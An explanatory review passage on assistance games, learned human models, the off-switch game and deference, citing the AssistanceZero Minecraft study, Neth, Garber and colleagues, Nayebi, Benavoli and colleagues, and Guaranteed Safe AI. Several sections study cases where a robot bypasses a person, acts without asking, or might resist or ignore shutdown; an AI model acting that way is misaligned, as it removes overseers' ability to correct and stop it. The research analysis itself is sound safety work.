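A designer who doesn't know which biases people have might let the robot learn them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with a neural network that learned how a person turns a reward function into a plan. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone cannot separate wants from errors, so Shah and colleagues added assumptions. In every version, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. In one, they also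 gave the network the person's reward function for some of the tasks. In another, they started by assuming that the person was close to optimal and then adjusted the network to fit her behaviour.

The tests used 12 simulated people moving around grids, some with biases and some without. Each score is the share of the maximum reward that a robot could collect by planning with what it had inferred.

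| How the robot got its human model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed that people are optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed that people are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned it, knowing the rewards for some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learned it, starting from near-optimal | 86.4% |
| Learned it with neither advantage | 2.6% |

The method in the bottom row predicted behaviour well. When the simulated person was optimal, it predicted 72 per cent of her moves in new grids, compared with 64 per cent for the method that started from the assumption that she was near-optimal. But the wants that the bottom-row method inferred were almost useless for helping her.

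Shah and colleagues still doubted that learning biases was practical, because their neural networks planned imprecisely. For an optimal person, an exact planner scored 98.1 per cent and the networks about 87 per cent. The researchers concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning. But an optimal person is the easiest case for the exact planner, because its fixed model fits that person. Across all 12 people it averaged only 71.9 per cent, and for the noisily rational person it scored 8.7 per cent. A designer who didn't know what kind of person the robot would meet would have done better with the networks.

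### Building houses with real people

In 2025, *AssistanceZero* tested an assistance game with real users. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft while an assistant tries to help. Only the person can see a transparent blueprint of the house. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either of them earns 1 unit, and each incorrect one loses 1. The assistant learns to predict the blueprint and the person's next actions, and uses these predictions to plan.

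To train the assistant, the researchers needed a simulated person. They compared eight human models with recordings of five people building houses. Two models had learned by trial and error to maximise reward, three imitated the recordings, and three combined imitation with planning. The table shows one or two examples of each kind. A model's prediction error is lower when it gives a higher probability to what people did.

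| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly noisily rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximising planner | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The noisily rational model, the standard assumption in this field, was the worst at predicting people and built much faster than they did. The imitation model predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell far behind real builders. The researchers chose the model that combined imitation with planning.

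They also paired assistants with simulated people they had not trained with. In most cases the assistant still reduced the person's work and the house was no less complete, so the assistant could tolerate some error in its human model. With the chosen model, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the simulated person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, much as developers train chatbots on examples of good answers, built only 3 per cent.

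In the study with real users, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with a human expert, in random order. They rated the assistance-game assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. The assistance-game assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. Participants were impressed that when they removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed others like them.

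This is good evidence that an assistant can help real people with an imperfect model of them. But the task avoids several of the difficulties that worry the theorists. People build from a blueprint, so they know exactly what they want, and the assistant's reward space covers every house they could be asked to build. A wrong block is also easy to remove.

### Why the theorems are bleaker than the experiments

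The theorems about distance concern the reward function a robot infers, but a wrong reward function doesn't always lead to wrong behaviour. Suppose Nora's robot infers the values in the bottom row of the discount table, where coffee is worth −909 and the night after it is worth 1,000. If the robot plans with its own rate of 0.91, it still makes her coffee, which is what she wants.

The error does more harm when circumstances change. If Nora buys decaffeinated coffee, which would not affect her night, the robot still expects her to lose 909 units by drinking it and refuses to make it. Skalse and Abate proved that even a correct version of the standard human models cannot guarantee the right ranking once the discount rate or the effects of actions change. Hong and colleagues limited their theorem to errors in θ for a similar reason, because in some environments a small disagreement about rewards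 leads to a large loss. The Minecraft study measured help directly, but only on houses of the same general kind as those in training.

The experiments also gave robots far fewer ways to be wrong. Hong and colleagues left only one number unknown in each task, and Chan and colleagues used at most 64 reward functions. The Minecraft task allows an enormous number of houses, but every block is worth the same, so no reward function in the set has huge payoffs that cancel out. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the reward space might avoid some of their negative results. The designer would then have to make sure the restricted space still contained the true reward function.

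A human model fails Skalse and Abate's test if even one reward function is a counterexample, however unlikely anyone is to have it. They also describe how a designer could get a guarantee for likely cases only. If a set of reward functions contains the true one with 99 per cent probability, the robot always chooses from that set, and the human model is ε-robust within it, then the one it chooses is within ε of the true one with at least 99 per cent probability. But to choose the set, the designer must already know a good deal about what people are likely to want.

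## Deference when people send misleading signals or know different things (2024–2026)

Under the off-switch theorem, a robot that is uncertain about what a person wants gains by waiting for her decision, provided she is rational. A designer who doubts the robot's model of what people want might therefore settle for a robot that asks before it acts. The theorem assumes that the person's decision always reflects what she wants, always reaches the robot intact, and draws on everything the robot knows. Since 2024, researchers have dropped these assumptions and found that the robot sometimes does better by not asking. Others have tried to build deference in directly, so that it depends less on a model of people.

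### One misleading answer in 82

Neth returns to the hotel that Robbie believes is worth between −10 and 90 to Harriet. Booking it without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a Harriet who never errs is worth 40.5. Now suppose that her answer misleads Robbie with probability ε, whether the hotel is good or bad:

- 90 per cent of the time the hotel is good, with an average value of 45, and Robbie books it only if her answer is right. This contributes 0.9 × 45 × (1 − ε).
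- 10 per cent of the time it is bad, with an average loss of 5, and Robbie books it only if her answer is wrong. This contributes −0.1 × 5 × ε.

Asking is therefore worth 40.5 − 41ε. Once ε exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2 per cent, Robbie does better by booking without asking.

The threshold depends on how confident Robbie is. With the original range of −40 to 60, Robbie would go on asking until nearly 31 per cent of answers were misleading. With a range of −1 to 99, it would stop at about one in 9,800. Neth's general point is that for any error rate above zero, Robbie would stop asking if it were confident enough.

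Answers can mislead for many reasons, such as a poor microphone that turns a "no" into a "yes", or Harriet may lie, bargain, or deceive herself about what she wants. A designer could program Robbie to assume that none of this happens. Neth replies that such a robot would do badly at tasks that require understanding people accurately, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy, so developers would be unlikely to use it for anything important. It would also have a false model of humans, which Milli and Carey had already shown can cause disobedience.

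### Listening without obeying

In this example, Robbie meets all the conditions of Good's theorem about free information, so hearing Harriet's answer never lowers its expected utility. But if Robbie defers, it must also follow her decision.

If 2 per cent of her answers mislead, deferring to her is worth 39.68. If Robbie could hear her answer and still choose for itself, it would book even after a refusal. She refuses a good hotel in 1.8 per cent of all cases and a bad one in 9.8 per cent, for a total of 11.6 per cent. A good hotel is worth 45 and a bad one −5, so booking after a refusal is worth about 2.8 on average. Robbie therefore books whatever she answers and gets 40 on average, the same as if it had not asked.

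The 1.2 per cent threshold is also the point at which the human's refusal stops changing Robbie's mind, so Robbie is willing to defer only when it would have followed her advice anyway. Neth calls a robot's remaining incentive to listen "cold comfort".

Some decision rules give a robot a reason not to listen at all. Good's theorem assumes that the robot maximises expected utility, but Neth points out that designers might prefer a robot that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, as many people do. One such rule, from the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability.

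Suppose a plan will gain 40 or lose 100 with equal probability, and a person's advice about it is right 90 per cent of the time. After hearing a "yes", a robot with this rule values the plan at −100 + 0.9² × 140 = 13.4, so it goes ahead. Before asking, it faces a 5 per cent chance of losing 100, a 50 per cent chance of doing nothing, and a 45 per cent chance of gaining 40. It values these chances together at −100 + 0.95² × 100 + 0.45² × 40 = −1.65. Doing nothing is worth 0, so it chooses not to ask. A robot that maximised expected utility would value the same advice at 13.

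This cautious robot avoids advice only because the advice might mislead it. If Harriet's decision were always right and took effect automatically, deferring could never turn out worse than acting or doing nothing, so this robot would defer too. The objection about decision rules therefore adds little in the off-switch game unless signals can mislead.

Good's theorem also assumes that the robot is certain it will update its probabilities correctly. Neth doubts that a real machine could be certain of this. Exact updating is too hard to compute in general, and a sufficiently advanced robot would know that its own hardware can fail. A robot with any doubt about its future updating can have reason to refuse free information.

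### When not asking is right

A referee for Neth's paper objected that a robot which doubts Harriet's answers perhaps shouldn't always defer to her. If Robbie's belief is accurate across many Harriets and 2 per cent of their answers mislead, customers receive 40 on average when Robbie books without asking and 39.68 when he always defers. Milli and colleagues had defended disobedience on the same grounds.

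Neth accepts this if Robbie has a reasonable prior. But suppose the hotels are really worth between −60 and 40. Robbie still books, and Harriet loses 10 on average. If Robbie had deferred, she would have gained about 7.5, even with the misleading answers. Deferring therefore leaves people a third of a unit worse off when Robbie's prior is right and about 17.5 better off when it is wrong. Designers had hoped that deference would protect people from a badly specified reward function. If deference depends on the prior, designers have to specify the prior correctly instead, which Neth presumes is equally hard.

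Neth argues that even if such failures were rare, a single one could be irreversible, and that people mislead others and themselves too often for anyone to assume rarity. Advocates of provably beneficial AI therefore face a dilemma. They can prove interesting guarantees from strong assumptions that real machines and people may not satisfy, or prove much less from weak assumptions that cover more machines. Neth allows that some assumptions in between might be "just right", but thinks too little is known about future AI to say.

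The dilemma is hardest to escape if the guarantee is that Robbie will always defer. A guarantee that Harriet loses little when Robbie doesn't defer could still hold with a small ε, but only if Robbie's prior were roughly right.

### What the robot knows and the human doesn't

Even a person who never errs may lack information that the robot has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, study this case in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). In their simplest example, a woman asks a robot to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has code that works on only one version, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

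| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the robot always asks. On version 1.0, she would gain 3 or lose 5, so she refuses. On version 2.0, she would lose 1 or gain 5, so she approves. The average payoff is 1.

The robot can do better by running legacy code without asking, which gives an average payoff of 1, and asking only about modern code. The person still refuses when she has version 1.0, which prevents a crash with a payoff of −5, and approves when she has version 2.0. The overall average rises to 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well. The robot therefore bypasses a perfectly rational person when the code is legacy, even though they share the same goal and asking carries no penalty.

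Garber and his co-authors prove that the robot can always defer to the human without loss if she already knows everything relevant that it learns from its observations, and that it never needs to defer if it already knows everything relevant that she learns from hers. The original off-switch game is an example of the first case, because the human in that game knows exactly what the action is worth to her.

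The robot could remedy this by sharing what it knows. If it told her in one word which code it had, she could decide correctly in all four cases, and the average would be 2. In general, the robot can always defer if it can communicate everything it observes. But a partial improvement in communication can make it defer less. In some games, allowing the robot one more possible message changes it from always asking to almost never asking.

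Giving the human more information can also make the robot ask her less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, when she can see only the first digit, the robot always asks, and the average payoff is 1. When she can see the whole number, the robot runs one type of code without asking, and the average rises to 1.33. Her extra information lets them avoid the worst combination and no others, but only if the robot asks less.

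She gains from the robot's independence in these games because its payoffs and probabilities are correct. Garber and colleagues warn that a payoff function may leave out some of what a person cares about. Suppose running legacy code on version 2.0 also ruins a backup, so her true loss is 9 instead of 1. A robot that doesn't know this still runs legacy code without asking, and the average payoff is −0.25. If it always asked, she would refuse on both versions and lose nothing.

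These results assume a single decision, free feedback, a rational human, and a game whose rules both players know. Garber and his co-authors leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also consider a human they think is more realistic, who doesn't ask herself why the robot is consulting her. The robot's incentives can be equally odd with this human, and giving her more information can lower the average payoff.

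### Rewarding the robot for waiting

Nayebi avoids deriving deference from the robot's uncertainty about what people want. His robot maximises a weighted sum of five parts, from the most to the least important:

1. deference, worth 1 if the robot waits for a human decision and −1 if it acts or switches itself off without one;
2. keeping the off switch usable;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding side effects that change what could be achieved later;
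5. doing its ordinary task.

The weights must be far enough apart that no gain in the lower-weighted parts can outweigh a loss of deference. Suppose the task is worth between −100 and 100 units, and the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.001. Acting without asking then loses 2 units of deference. The most the robot could gain through the third, fourth and fifth parts is 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.3, so it waits.

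Under Nayebi's first theorem, every optimal policy for such a robot in a single round waits for the human, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids side effects. Within those limits, the robot does its task as well as it can. The theorem holds regardless of how information is divided between the robot and the human or how often the human errs. In the file example, the robot would always ask, and since Nayebi's version allows messages, it could tell her which code it had. But a self-driving car following such a policy would also wait for a decision from a toddler.

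Proving that the robot defers therefore requires no model of the human, but proving that people benefit requires one. Nayebi shows that a robot can obey people and leave them worse off, or disobey them and still benefit them. To prove a benefit, he assumes two of Carey and Everitt's conditions: the human always stops the robot when she should expect stopping to be better, and stopping does no harm on average.

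The first condition is close to the rationality that the original theorem required, but breaking it has different consequences. In Neth's example, Robbie stops asking because Harriet is unreliable, which exposes her to every error in its prior. Nayebi's robot would still ask, so her own mistakes would harm her. If 2 per cent of her answers were misleading, she would receive the 39.68 or 7.5 calculated above.

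A real robot would have to learn the five parts from data. Nayebi proves that the probability of a failure in a single round is at most a constant times the robot's errors in learning and planning. With the weights above, the constant is about 15, and learning errors count four times. To guarantee a failure rate below 1 per cent, a robot that planned perfectly would have to be within about 0.00017 units of the intended total in every possible situation, not just on average.

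His theorem for many rounds applies only to robots that hardly plan ahead. It requires each safety margin to exceed a term for what the robot could gain or lose later, which is 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weighted maximums of all five parts. The margin for side effects is always smaller than that part's weight, while the sum is more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1. This requires a discount factor γ below 1/9, so the robot must value the next step's reward at less than a ninth of the current step's.

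The robot also relies on its own beliefs to judge whether the switch still works. If it mistakes an action that disables the switch for a harmless one, as in Carey's example of two actions with the same name, it expects no penalty for taking that action. Carey wanted his shutdown module to work despite such errors. Nayebi's design does protect people from a wrong task reward if the other four parts are accurate and people notice when to say no.

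### Letting people decline to choose

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon examine a different weakness in the human model, the assumption that people can compare any two options. Robots usually learn from choices between two options, and people have to pick one even if they can't compare them. Suppose Harriet cares about both price and quiet but has no fixed trade-off between them. She picks a cheap, noisy hotel over an expensive, quiet one on Monday, then picks the quiet one on Tuesday. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat the reversal as a mistake.

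Benavoli and colleagues prove that a rational person who settles conflicts between her concerns by varying the weight on each looks like someone who makes random errors. If the robot is also certain about her utility, it never defers to her. They call the usual way of collecting preferences "flawed from the start" because it forces people to make these choices.

Their remedy is to let the person say she can't compare the options, and to have the robot learn several utility functions at once. They prove that, with these changes, neither acting nor doing nothing is clearly better than deferring if she is rational. This is weaker than the original theorem, because deferring may not be clearly better either. If she makes real errors and the robot is uncertain, whether it should defer depends on the case.

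The robot still has to know a good deal about her. The model gives it a prior over her utility functions and the size of her random errors, and treats both as common knowledge. The paper answers several criticisms like Neth's by noting that the model already includes human error, and that people have no reason to lie to a robot that maximises their own payoff. That deals with deliberate lies, but not with someone like Bob, who sincerely misreports what is good for him. Including errors in the model doesn't restore deference either, since allowing for them is what makes Robbie stop asking. The paper acknowledges that how an AI should keep updating its beliefs is an open problem, and it leaves Garber's case, in which human and robot have different beliefs about the world, to future work.

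For shutdown commands, they propose ranking obedience strictly above tasks. Suppose obeying a command is worth 100 and each task is worth 10. With eleven tasks left, a robot that adds up these values does better by ignoring the command. No finite bonus for obedience is safe if the number of tasks is unlimited. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because every obedient plan would then be infinitely good and the robot couldn't choose between them. They therefore have the robot compare plans first by obedience, and consider tasks only to break ties. Such utilities are called non-Archimedean, because no amount of the lower good adds up to the higher one.

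They prove that a robot with this ranking will neither block a shutdown that the human wants nor cause one that she doesn't, and that the ranking doesn't change its choice among tasks. The value of stopping has to depend on her current instruction. If the training data omitted that instruction, the robot would learn whichever outcome people had usually preferred, and might shut itself down or resist shutdown regardless of what she said. They suggest building the ranking into the robot and having it learn only her preferences about tasks, but have not yet worked out how to implement this.

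Under this proposal, an AI needs no prior over what people want in order to obey a shutdown command. When the authors add human error, they assume that it affects only the person's choices about tasks and not the shutdown command, which they consider simple enough for anyone to understand. They also expect the AI to be used where stopping is safe, as when a pilot can take over from an autopilot. Ranking one rule strictly above all others works less well when the rule is vaguer. A robot that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive out for coffee, because any drive carries some risk of a fatal accident.

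### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers propose proofs about how a whole AI system affects its surroundings, rather than about its incentives. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-wrote, describes a family of such methods, each with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

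Two of these components involve people. The world model will often have to include human behaviour, and the authors doubt that anyone could write an accurate and understandable model of that behaviour. They suggest listing a range of things a person might do and proving that the specification holds for each one. For example, engineers might prove that a household robot never hits Nora, whichever way she walks, without predicting where she will go.

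This doesn't help if the specification is that the robot should benefit her, because her behaviour then matters as evidence of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would rule out a proof that allowed for every possible link between her behaviour and what she wants. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a "provably beneficial" specification based on CIRL may need assumptions about how behaviour relates to preferences, and that reward learning can be highly sensitive to such assumptions, citing Skalse and Abate's results among others. Some useful specifications avoid the problem, such as a requirement that a DNA synthesiser provably cannot make certain pathogens.

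They also show how doubt about the world model weakens the guarantee. If the model has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong at each step, a proof of safety over 1,000 steps supports only about 37 per cent confidence that the real system will stay safe throughout.

### When proofs are cheap

In 2024, Dalrymple and his co-authors wrote that formal proofs about software were very burdensome, but that AI might make them easier. AI has since done that. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's language model Claude proved security properties of compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. The month before, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented a complete computer-checked proof, which Claude wrote in 11 days, largely on its own. Along the way,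 Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs.

People don't have to trust the AI that writes such a proof. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small program checks every step and rejects any invalid proof, so the AI can try again. But the checker tests only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the software proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled computing environment. Engineers can compare that modelled environment with a real chip and operating system.

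A machine could also easily prove that Robbie defers whenever fewer than 1.2 per cent of Harriet's answers mislead it. The proof would not show how many of her answers are misleading, or whether hotels are really worth between −10 and 90 to her. A machine-checked proof of Nayebi's theorem would not show that people switch a robot off when they should, and a machine-checked proof of the strict ranking would not show that people never give a shutdown command by mistake. Proofs about CIRL would still depend on the assumptions that the reward space contains what Nora wants and that the human model correctly links her wants to her actions.

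Dalrymple and his co-authors expect AI to help with specifications too, such as by finding cases where two candidate specifications disagree. A person would still have to say which one is right in each case, and that person's answer could mislead the machine as easily as Harriet's.
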